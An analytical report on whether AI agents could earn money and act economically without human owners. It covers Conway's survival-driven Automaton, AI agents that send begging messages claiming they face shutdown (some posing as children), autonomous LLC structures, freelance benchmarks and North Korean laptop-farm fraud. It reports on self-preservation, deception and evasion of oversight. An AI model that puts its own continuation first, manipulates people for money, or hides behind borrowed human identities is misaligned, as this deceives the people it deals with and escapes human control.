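Truth Terminal never had to earn money to keep running. By contrast, Conway, a project that appeared in February 2026, has a software template called the Automaton that gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it run only as long as it can pay for its computing. According to Bankless, the program wakes at regular intervals to check its tasks and balance, economises when the balance is low, and stops when it reaches zero. A companion service, Conway Cloud, is meant to sell it computing without a person having to open an account or approve the purchase. Most of the parts already existed, including x402, a protocol that programs use to pay each other over the web. Bankless finds it somewhat concerning that the design puts survival ahead of finishing any task.

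The project's creator, known as Sigil, describes an automaton as self-improving and self-replicating, with "No human operator required". These are claims about a design, and no audited accounts or verified record of customers' payments support them. A wallet on a public blockchain would let anyone check what came in, but a customer's payment looks the same there as a developer's top-up, so a positive balance would prove little unless somebody also identified the payers. In an update to the same document, Sigil mentions buying more servers for Conway Cloud, so a person owns at least some of the machines that these supposedly sovereign agents are meant to rent.

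Figures for self-funding agents are scarce. One set comes from *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, on samiopenlife, a blog in the voice of an AI agent. The agent spent its budget of $30 a day on the computing needed to run it, and earned back about 2 percent. It tried five ways of making money, and all had failed by day 40. Of two Japanese publishing platforms, Zenn suspended its account without giving a reason and Qiita limited how often it could post. Clients on NEAR Agent Market turned down every bid it made. It also advertised itself on ClawGig, the marketplace for agents mentioned earlier, but got no jobs. Nobody has audited the account, but an agent or owner who wanted to impress readers would be unlikely to invent such poor results. Somebody else must have paid the other $2,320, since the agent was still running on day 79.

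An agent that cannot sell anything can still ask for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by September 2026, the staff of the news site Futurism were getting a stream of messages from AI agents that begged for $20 and said they faced shutdown without it. Some of the agents pretended to be children. Truth Terminal used the same method on a larger scale, but Andreessen knew he was dealing with a bot and its maker.

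### Emptying a company of people

Software can control a wallet by holding the key that moves the coins, but it cannot legally own the coins, sue a thief, or sign a lease. A company can do all of these things, which raises the question of whether a company could be left with no people and only software in charge.

In his book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that buys back its own shares until it has no owner but itself. It then replaces its workers with machines, and eventually its managers too. With nobody left, the company still holds property, makes contracts and trades as before. Dan-Cohen used this thought experiment to ask whether the law's treatment of organisations depends on the people inside them. An ordinary American corporation that tried this would quickly run into trouble, because it can't vote its own shares,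 and in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, every director must be a human being.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks a limited liability company, or LLC, avoids these obstacles. An LLC has "members" instead of shareholders and doesn't need a board. Its members can run it largely as they choose under a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern set out the idea in 2014 and developed it in later work. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that a legally binding agreement can give effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. An operating agreement could therefore require the company to do what a certain program determines. If the founder then leaves, and the law allows the company to carry on with no members, the program governs a legal person. The legal rights belong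 to the company, not to the software.

The founder's departure is the step most open to challenge. Bayern (2019), in a post for Oxford's law faculty, argues that it matters less than it seems. He asks what difference it makes if one human keeps a formal power to change the agreement, particularly if a contract forbids that person to use it. He compares a company with no members to one with thousands who can't do anything because the agreement requires them to act unanimously. He also relies on the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal organisation, so if one jurisdiction allows companies without people, the others will mostly have to deal with them. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says that such structures already work and would be very hard to prevent.

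Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts most of this in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and finds it alarming. The title refers to legal entities that have no human controllers. The paper predicts that they will prosper first and most in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people because the threat of prison doesn't deter a program. Having a company would also give an algorithm an identity under which it could trade and build up wealth without anyone realising it was an algorithm. The company would then be a front business in the sense used here, but with no person behind it.

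LoPucki blames four features of company law. Algorithms can lawfully control many types of company in many countries, and companies can move easily from one legal system to another. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. Governments also compete for registrations, which discourages each of them from being strict.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that American LLC law gives AI no indirect route to legal personhood. He objects partly because of the wording of the statutes, which treat an operating agreement as something that members make and the loss of the last member as a reason to wind up the company. Where a statute lets a company survive for a while without members, the obvious purpose is to let an heir or a new investor step in after, say, the sole owner's death. Scherer also doubts that judges would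 read such a provision as allowing a company to remain without members permanently, which no legislature intended. He would rather treat AI systems as something like agents, with a human or a company always responsible for them.

Bayern replies to objections of this kind in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He considers the suggestions that courts will find his reading too far from legal experience, fear a robot takeover, or hold that law exists to promote human rights, and he does not think any of these would stop the arrangement from working. LoPucki wrote in an April 2018 newspaper article that the consensus among legal scholars is that anyone can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. Scherer's article suggests that LoPucki overstated the consensus, and courts do not appear to have ruled on whether such control is lawful.

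Scherer seems to have the stronger argument about a company with no members. A judge faced with an unpaid supplier and such a company has good reason to find that the company has dissolved, and several ways to do so. But Scherer's objections have little force against Bayern's weaker version, in which one member remains on paper and never intervenes. That arrangement is ordinary in law, since many small companies have a single owner and nothing obliges that owner to take an interest.

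Another route is to declare AI systems legal persons directly. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* compares this with what it calls the "alchemy" of algorithmic entities, starting from the Restatement's rule that only a person can be a principal or an agent. More recent proposals try to get the practical benefits without either approach. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests an "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AI systems but owned by humans. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and creditors and regulators would have its owners to pursue. Morrison's draft technical memo, *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (2026), instead describes how an agent with no human or organisation behind it might enter itself in a register and so become eligible for payments. The memo is an individual submission to the body that publishes internet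 standards. It has no official standing and expires in January 2027.

### Fewer questions about owners, more bans on AI

LoPucki complained that governments do not know who controls the companies they register. For a time, the United States seemed to be about to fix this. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small American companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, who their beneficial owners were. Beneficial owners are the people who ultimately own or control a company, whatever name is on the paperwork. New companies also had to name whoever had filed their formation papers.

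FinCEN exempted domestic companies from beneficial ownership reporting in an interim rule of March 2025. The final rule, which makes the exemption permanent, took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported, as the U.S. Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that even these need not report American owners. The exemption is FinCEN's decision and leaves the Act itself in place, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to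 the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) cautions that the issue may return for domestic companies.

The change matters for an AI-run company, but perhaps not very much. A nominal owner could have met the reporting requirement by giving a name and leaving out who made the decisions. A company with no people would have had nobody to report, which might have attracted attention if FinCEN had checked. The bank's identity check is still the more serious obstacle, because a company with no people has no owners to name. It could trade in cryptocurrency without a bank, but would struggle to pay rent, wages or tax.

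The federal government has stopped asking American companies about their owners, but several states have passed laws to deny AI systems any legal status. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, most recently, Tennessee. Tennessee's bill excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

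Some of these measures had little to do with AI at first. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces a Washington State bill to a local vote that gave the Snohomish River legal rights. In response, a state representative proposed denying legal status to nonhuman things in general, including AI, the weather, astronomical objects and gases in the atmosphere. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri list the same 11 categories, and all three bills borrow their definitions from Utah. In most of these states, legislators did not debate AI as a separate question.

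Other bills deal with companies directly. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474* would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any legal entity, or in similar roles, and would void any attempt to appoint one. Missouri also would not recognise AI systems as capable of owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from company office.

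A law that only denies personhood to AI does not affect Bayern's argument, because in his scheme the legal person is the company. A ban on AI managers is more of an obstacle. If a court applied the Missouri text to an operating agreement that hands every decision to a program, it might well find that the program held a "similar role" and that the arrangement was void. But the founder could form the company in another state and argue, under the internal affairs doctrine, that Missouri's rules about managers do not apply. A human manager who accepts every recommendation the software makes would also satisfy the text. Enforcing the ban against that arrangement would require proof that the manager never really decides anything, which is difficult to establish even when the person giving the orders is human.

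### When a person will do

Truth Terminal operated without any of these structures. Ayrey could pass an identity check, sign a sale and move the coins, and buyers knew whom they were dealing with. To hold money or buy things, an agent can get from a willing person nearly everything that LoPucki fears it would get from an algorithmic entity, including a respectable identity to trade behind. This arrangement does not depend on an untested reading of LLC law, and the state bans do not cover it because the owner and the manager are both human.

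The arrangement has drawbacks for the agent, because a person can keep the money, lose interest, die or switch the software off. The person also takes on the legal risk, and may come to resent it. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that by early 2025 a review had found Ayrey legally responsible for the bot's wallet, intellectual property and general management. He passed these responsibilities to a new foundation, which can hire staff and buy processors for the bot. He said he aimed to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity" that year. A foundation still needs people to run it, but it can replace them when they leave, and it keeps the assets separate from any one person's debts.

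A company without owners would be worth the trouble mainly to an agent that could find nobody to act for it, or that expected any human owner to object to its plans. An agent with nobody to act for it would struggle to set the company up, since somebody has to found and fund it. The second case is more worrying, because a founder might set up such a company for a harmless purpose and walk away, and the software might later do things the founder would have stopped. Even then, the company would need customers, suppliers and probably a bank, any of which might ask to speak to a person.

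So it matters more how easily an agent can find a willing human. Truth Terminal is not much of a guide, because its human was the man who built it, and he was involved before it had any assets. It does show that strangers will send an AI system money, some as a joke and some hoping for a profit. It is much harder to find a stranger who can be trusted to hold that money and spend it as the agent asks.

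## Whether AI agents can earn a living as freelancers

Selling work on gig platforms could give an agent a steadier income than the gifts that Truth Terminal received, and it requires no lease, stock or staff. The agent's work would have to be good enough for clients to accept, and the fees would have to cover its computing costs. Researchers have tested the quality of agents' work fairly carefully, but there is much less evidence on whether an agent could profit from it.

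### Real projects with known prices

The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for money. As Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remote Labor Index*, the team advertised on Upwork in 43 categories of work and recruited 358 freelancers, who had earned an average of about $23,000 on the platform. Most of them sold the team copies of past projects, along with the instructions and files, for $41 on average. The team kept fewer than half of the 550 projects it collected this way, and added some digital work from elsewhere online with the makers' permission.

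Half of the projects cost $200 or less, though some expensive ones raised the average to about $633. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

An agent receives the brief, the files and a list of the formats that the judges' software can open, and has to hand in finished work without asking the client anything. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's. Each votes on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the job they had commissioned, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

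The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. However, the team audited every piece of work the judges passed, so the launch scores are unlikely to be much too high.

The human baseline is harder to interpret because freelancers who sell old projects presumably pick ones that went well, and the index does not measure how often a second freelancer with the same brief would match the first. An automation rate of 50 percent would therefore not mean that a typical freelancer is twice as good as the agent.

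### From 2.5 percent to 41 percent

An agent called Manus had the best score at launch, completing 2.5 percent of the projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 managed 1.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8 percent. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. The latest figures come from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, whose *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on 10 November with 41.3 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months, but a score of 41 percent can double only once more before it reaches the 100 percent limit.

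Part of the rise probably comes from changes in how the testers ran the agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the early tests. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs more. It also gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. But all three models in the July test had the improved set-up and their scores still varied widely, so the model itself seems to matter a great deal, even allowing for Fable 5's larger budget.

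### Why clients would reject the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons judges gave for agents' failures in roughly 400 evaluations at launch. Poor quality was the most common, affecting 45.6 percent of the agents' work. Work was incomplete in 35.7 percent of cases, included corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 percent, and had parts that did not match each other in 14.8 percent. The percentages overlap because some work failed in several ways. Judges saw eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes, and a house that looked different in each 3D view.

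The agents often missed problems that anyone who opened these files would have noticed. This is because agents are poor at checking their own work, especially when they have to look at something or try it out. For example, an agent can write the code for a computer game more easily than it can play the game and notice that it is ugly.

Newer models make subtler mistakes. One project in the July test asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid and discovered the problem later, when a builder needed the model.

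The Center for AI Safety ran into the same weakness when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the AI judge until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched that of the human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for the human judges, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 percent. An agent that works alone has no better judge than this to decide when a job is ready to send. The agent that criticises drafts improved results, but it presumably misses some of the same faults.

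Taking only short jobs would not protect an agent either, because the Center found that success rates on the index do not fall as projects get longer. Current models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. The type of work is a better guide to how well agents do. According to Welingelichte Kringen, they do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and collecting data, and worst at building plans and other projects in which many files have to fit together. An agent that sold only logos and sound effects might therefore do considerably better than its overall score suggests.

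### Tests on simpler jobs

Other tests of freelance work are easier for agents. *UpBench* (2025) uses 322 real jobs from Upwork, including translation, transcription, data collection and coding, and deliberately favors simple, well-defined projects. It grades each job against a rubric, a checklist of criteria for that job. The Remote Labor Index team also tried rubrics but dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. The same agent would probably have a higher success rate on UpBench than on the Remote Labor Index, even though both draw on Upwork.

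OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. It tested whether language models could earn a total of $1 million by completing over 1,400 freelance software engineering tasks from Upwork, which paid about $700 each on average. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) notes that the leading models of the time could not solve most of these tasks, and offers a similar set of over 1,100 programming tasks that a computer can grade. Programming suits agents unusually well because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, and automatic tests can check whether the result works. Another project in the Remote Labor Index called for a cartoon that builds trust in a tree-care company, which no automatic test can measure.

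The kind of task matters at least as much as the grading. Mazeika and colleagues point out that models were close to human level in another OpenAI test, GDPval, which covers single tasks such as writing, web search and office administration. But the same generation of models completed at most one in forty whole projects. A freelance job often combines several tasks a model can do with one it can't, and the client pays for the whole job.

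None of these tests requires an agent to find a client, keep a good reputation or pass an identity check. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents can do a whole job. A later trial at Epoch supports their conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models, including Fable 5.2, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

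### What an agent needs to break even

Suppose an agent takes a job at price w, and the client pays only if the work is acceptable, which happens with probability p. The platform keeps a share f of the payment. Each attempt costs c in computing, whether it succeeds or not. On average the agent receives p × w × (1 − f) per attempt, so it makes a profit when

p > c / (w(1 − f))

For a $200 job with a 10 percent fee and $10 of computing, p must exceed about 5.6 percent. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 would already have made a small profit in July 2026. But the result depends heavily on the cost of an attempt, and the $10 figure is an assumption. The table gives the success rate an agent would need at higher costs, for the median and average price in the Remote Labor Index.

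| Computing cost per attempt | Where the figure comes from | Needed at $200 | Needed at $633 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Assumption | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| $26.54 | Fable 5.2's average cost on another set of tasks | 14.7% | 4.7% |
| $50 | The usual spending limit in the July test | 27.8% | 8.8% |
| $150 | The spending limit for Fable 5 | 83.3% | 26.3% |

The second figure is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page that compares models by price and performance. It is based on tasks that are not freelance projects, so it is a rough guide at best. The spending limits overstate the usual cost because the Center for AI Safety set them high enough for most projects to finish without reaching them.

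Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 percent is above every break-even rate in the table except the 83.3 percent needed for a $200 job on which the agent spends the full $150. It could spend up to about $74 on each attempt at a $200 job without losing money. A year earlier, the same calculation would have ruled out almost any agent.

The right-hand column is probably too generous, because its figures are based on the assumption that agents succeed as often at expensive jobs as at cheap ones. The six projects that Manus completed at launch were worth $1,720, or about $287 each, which is less than half the average price. Across all 240 attempts, Manus would have earned an average of $7.17, or $6.45 after a 10 percent fee. It would have lost money if it spent more than $6.45 per attempt, and the testers allowed up to $30.

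### What a failed job costs

So far the calculation treats a failure as free apart from the computing. On a gig platform, a client who receives an eight-second video can demand a refund, open a dispute and leave a bad rating that future clients will read. If L is the total cost of a failed job, including the work it loses the agent later, the condition becomes

p > (c + L) / (w(1 − f) + L)

For the same $200 job with $10 of computing, an L of $50 raises the required success rate from 5.6 to 26 percent. An L of $100 raises it to 39 percent, which Fable 5.2 only just exceeds. These values are guesses, but they aren't unreasonably high, since a bad review that puts off a single client could cost the agent a whole $200 job.

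A new account is especially vulnerable to bad reviews. If an agent satisfies 41.3 percent of its clients, the chance that its first five are all satisfied is about 1 percent. For a freelancer who satisfies 90 percent, the chance is 59 percent. Most clients can choose among many sellers and have little reason to pick one whose reviews are mainly complaints. An agent that depends on reviews to find work therefore probably needs to satisfy well over half its clients, even where it could profit from far fewer according to the first formula.

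Finding clients also costs money. An agent has to read job posts and write proposals, most of which win no work, and c should include the cost of the computing this takes. The self-funding agent described earlier had every bid rejected on one marketplace, so the quality of its work made no difference there.

Freelancing would be easier than the tests in some ways. Real clients answer questions and ask for revisions, so an agent could still be paid after a rejected first draft. Some clients would also accept work below the professional standard, particularly if the price is low. An agent can turn down jobs it is likely to fail, although, given the trouble with the AI judge, it would probably often guess wrong. These advantages could raise the success rate considerably for small, standard jobs, but demand for such jobs is shrinking.

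### Clients who can do it themselves

A client who might hire an agent to design a poster can ask ChatGPT to make it instead. In early 2026 Upwork told investors that AI was cutting into contracts worth $500 or less, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). The site also cites a count by Vollna, a data company, of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. There were fewer new projects in 11 of 12 main categories, with falls of 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by a further 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market.

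An agent looking for its first clients would therefore be best at the jobs that clients have stopped posting, and it would compete for the remaining ones with freelancers who have the same models and a record of good reviews. Freelancers are also under pressure to charge less. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent over a year, while their average value fell by 13 percent. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7 percent of digital freelancers had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. A fall in w raises the success rate an agent needs, though cheaper computing would lower it.

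Well-paid work that involves AI is still plentiful, but it is less likely to suit an agent working alone. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Huxiu notes that nearly half of the AI-related IT projects on Upwork ask for expert-level experience, which would be hard to demonstrate with a new account.

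### Whose account it is

Most figures on AI in freelancing are about people who use it. Huxiu reports that 76 percent of freelancers on Fiverr use AI tools, and describes a marketing consultant who took on twice as many clients with the help of AI and charged 20 percent more per hour. An agent with its own account would have to choose jobs, check the work and deal with complaints alone, which a freelancer like this consultant does for the AI.

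The difference affects profit as well as responsibility. The judges of the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a piece of work was good enough. If a freelancer spent that long checking an agent's draft, the check would cost less than $6 at $30 an hour. It might take longer in practice, because the judges had a professional's version to compare the work with. The freelancer could then repair faults that the agent had missed. Clients already pay for this kind of repair. In the PYMNTS survey, 36.6 percent of the freelancers had been asked to fix or finish something that AI had made. A person working with a current agent can probably earn more than the agent could alone.

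Upwork designed its rules around that partnership. In July 2026 it began letting invited users connect outside AI agents to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, an agent may search the site, read information and draft text freely. It may also prepare a proposal or job post, but the user must confirm the text before it goes out. Only the user can enter a contract or move money. Agent-written messages must be labeled as such. Users may not pass off an agent's work as human, and they are responsible for everything the agent does.

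This allows users to delegate to an agent, but it does not allow an agent to hold its own account. Users who approve every proposal without reading it provide little supervision. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* reports that Upwork's own research institute found that agents still struggle with real tasks and need strong human oversight, which gives Upwork some reason to want real supervision.

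Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do very small tasks for a few cents or dollars, has a different reason to object to automated workers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* describes the site as a marketplace for human judgment, so an answer from a bot is a problem in itself. Many Upwork clients are buying a logo or a working website and may not care how the seller made it, as long as it is good and they know what they are paying for.

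No platform appears to have published a count of the agents that sell work through it. The labels on Upwork could eventually provide one, but only for agents whose users follow the rules. Better tools don't bring an agent with no sponsor much closer to having its own account, because it would still have to borrow an identity, however good its work. In its review of 2025, Upwork reports a 22 percent rise in the number of freelancers whose identity it has verified, and extra checks at sign-in to stop bots. Platforms also have experience with sellers who misrepresent who they are, from remote workers with hidden employers.

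## North Korean remote workers as a precedent

For years, North Korea has earned foreign currency by placing IT workers in remote jobs at companies that believe they have hired somebody else. The workers apply under other people's names, and helpers in the United States lend them identities, addresses and companies. American courts have sent several of the helpers to prison for fraud, identity theft and money laundering. This is the best-documented example of remote work done at scale for a hidden principal. It is relevant to AI agents because it shows how large such an arrangement can grow and how long it can go unnoticed.

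### Workers and income

Most estimates go back to a UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. According to Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*, the Panel estimated that about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 at home together brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. NK News reports that the Panel also gave an estimate of up to 10,000 workers abroad. The Panel disbanded in April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the income at $350 million to $800 million as of 2024.

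The Panel's income range works out to $62,500 to $150,000 a year per worker if there are 4,000 workers, or $25,000 to $60,000 if there are 10,000. Both ranges are believable for a programmer, so they do not help settle the headcount. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *N. Korea* (2024) relays a less believable finding from the Panel, that IT workers abroad earn $15,000 to $60,000 a month. Even at $15,000 a month, 4,000 workers would bring in $720 million a year, more than the Panel's maximum of $600 million. The monthly figure may describe only the most successful workers.

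The workers keep a small percentage of their pay, and the agency that sent them abroad takes the rest. WorldECR (2025) reports that a multinational team that took over the Panel's work found that nearly all North Korean IT work benefits bodies under UN sanctions for their part in the country's weapons programmes. These bodies are the workers' hidden principals. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticises the team for treating the workers mainly as a branch of North Korean hacking, which obscures that they are also a business run for revenue.

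### The court cases

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, ran what investigators call a laptop farm. Employers posted work laptops to her home for staff who supposedly lived there, and North Korean workers used the machines from abroad. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies under 68 stolen identities. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. She charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help (Fortune, 2025), about 1 percent of the total. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

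A few weeks earlier the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Investigators seized about 200 computers and 29 bank and payment accounts. The accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the money had presumably been moved already. In November 2025 the department announced five guilty pleas, including one from Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to overseas workers. They used the identities to get jobs at 40 companies.

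In April 2026, a court in Boston sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months in prison, the Justice Department reports. In its most recent action, on 13 October, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. The FBI had carried out operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that prosecutors accuse the two arrested men, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo, of hosting laptops from 2019 to 2026. The department did not answer when asked whether their case is connected to the Texas searches.

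| Scheme | Period | US companies | Earned | Helpers' known pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | October 2020 to October 2023 | 309 | Over $17 million | $176,850 |
| Wang and Wang, New Jersey | 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | $696,000 among six people |
| Three men, Georgia | September 2019 to November 2022 | Not stated | About $1.28 million | About $59,000 |
| Prince and others, Florida | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 for Prince alone |
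| Bostelle and Pena Carrillo (alleged) | 2019 to 2026 | About 70 | Over $3 million | Not stated |

The Chapman dates come from Apostol (2025), in *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*.

Each scheme lasted at least three years, but individual jobs were probably much shorter. Chapman's workers earned an average of about $55,000 per company, the Wangs' about $50,000, and the Florida scheme's less than $15,000. Since a full-time programmer in the United States often earns over $100,000 a year, many workers must have left within months or held only small contracts. Some employers may have dismissed them for poor work without learning whom they had hired.

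The helpers' share of the earnings ranged from about 1 percent for Chapman to 14 percent for the Wangs and their associates. One of the Georgia men, Audricus Phagnasay, lent his identity and hosted laptops for a known total of $3,450. Truth Terminal relied on its maker, but the North Korean cases show that strangers will also lend their names, some for very little money.

Companies also helped the workers. *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Wangs' shell companies had no staff, did no business, and existed to make the workers look legitimate and to receive their pay. Erick Prince's company in Florida was closer to a front business as defined earlier, because it had contracts to supply employers with "certified" IT workers. Other firms help without knowing it. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker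 scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX Systems, told CNN that a growing number of staffing agencies vouch for such workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds.

### Jobs held with the help of AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes many accounts whose users relied on its model Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. They used it to invent careers, tailor applications and prepare for interviews, but about 80 percent of the use looked like the daily work of people who already had a job, such as writing code, fixing it and answering colleagues. In one of the simulated prompts Anthropic uses to illustrate the case, the user asks what the emoticon ^_^ means.

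Anthropic concludes that these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, but their employers were satisfied. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed that limit. The claim that the workers depended completely on Claude is probably too strong, because Anthropic sees only what people ask Claude, and a competent programmer who hands over every task can look much like someone who can't program. Still, some employers were paying a salary for work that was largely Claude's and evidently did not realise it.

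The security company Recorded Future followed a group that sent up to 60 job applications a day under at least 22 invented identities and got into at least 10 organisations, according to ITPro's *'The scale of PurpleDelta's operation is easy to miss'*. In interviews, the group's members asked ChatGPT the questions and read its answers aloud, including wrong ones. North Korean workers are also moving into healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

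Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. If job fraud changes in the same way, the person behind each false identity will have less and less to do.

### How the schemes came to light

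Employers sometimes catch North Korean remote workers quickly. The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026) describes one who started a job on 15 August 2025 and lost it ten days later because the logins kept coming from China. The employer had a security company, LevelBlue, watching for such signs.

Security companies have also uncovered whole groups. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Nisos infiltrated one. The Singapore company Group-IB exposed another, partly because its members kept reusing the same invented developers with a few personal details changed. Group-IB also found the group's store of forged documents and application templates. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's report *“개발자 지원합니다”···알고보니 북한 IT 인력의 위장 취업* dates the second group's activity from at least 2021 to March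 2026. Anthropic first found the accounts on its service through other people's public reports, then found more through intelligence that partners shared privately.

It is less clear how the American prosecutions began, because the official announcements of 2025 list what investigators seized but not what first alerted them. After the Texas searches, an FBI official said that close work with private companies had been central. When investigators reach a laptop farm, they can learn a great deal at once. Chapman had put a note on each machine naming the company and identity that went with it, and investigators found more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023.

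Banks were well placed to notice something wrong, since several workers' wages went into Chapman's own accounts and millions of dollars passed through those of the Wangs' shell companies. None of the 2025 announcements credits a bank with the discovery, but American banks have to keep their reports of suspicious transactions secret, so banks may still have played a part. The announcements don't mention informers either, but in April 2026 the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about other people in the network.

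### How far the comparison holds

An AI agent has no body to send to an office or put in front of a camera. The North Korean workers could not show up either, for different reasons, so they paid people to do it for them. Two of the Georgia men took drug tests on the workers' behalf. According to an FBI advisory that Greig quotes, Americans now also attend interviews and meetings for the workers and submit fingerprints. The recruiters often pose as Chinese, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine, so a helper may know that the arrangement is dishonest but not whom it serves. The helpers' share of the earnings suggests that an AI agent could also get around its lack of a body by paying people, as a business expense.

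The same advisory describes workers who win a job and then pass all of it to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. The North Korean worker handles the correspondence and keeps the rest of the salary, without doing the work or appearing in person. An AI agent could do most of that correspondence today. Agents' ability to do the work themselves therefore matters less, as long as they can find and pay people who will.

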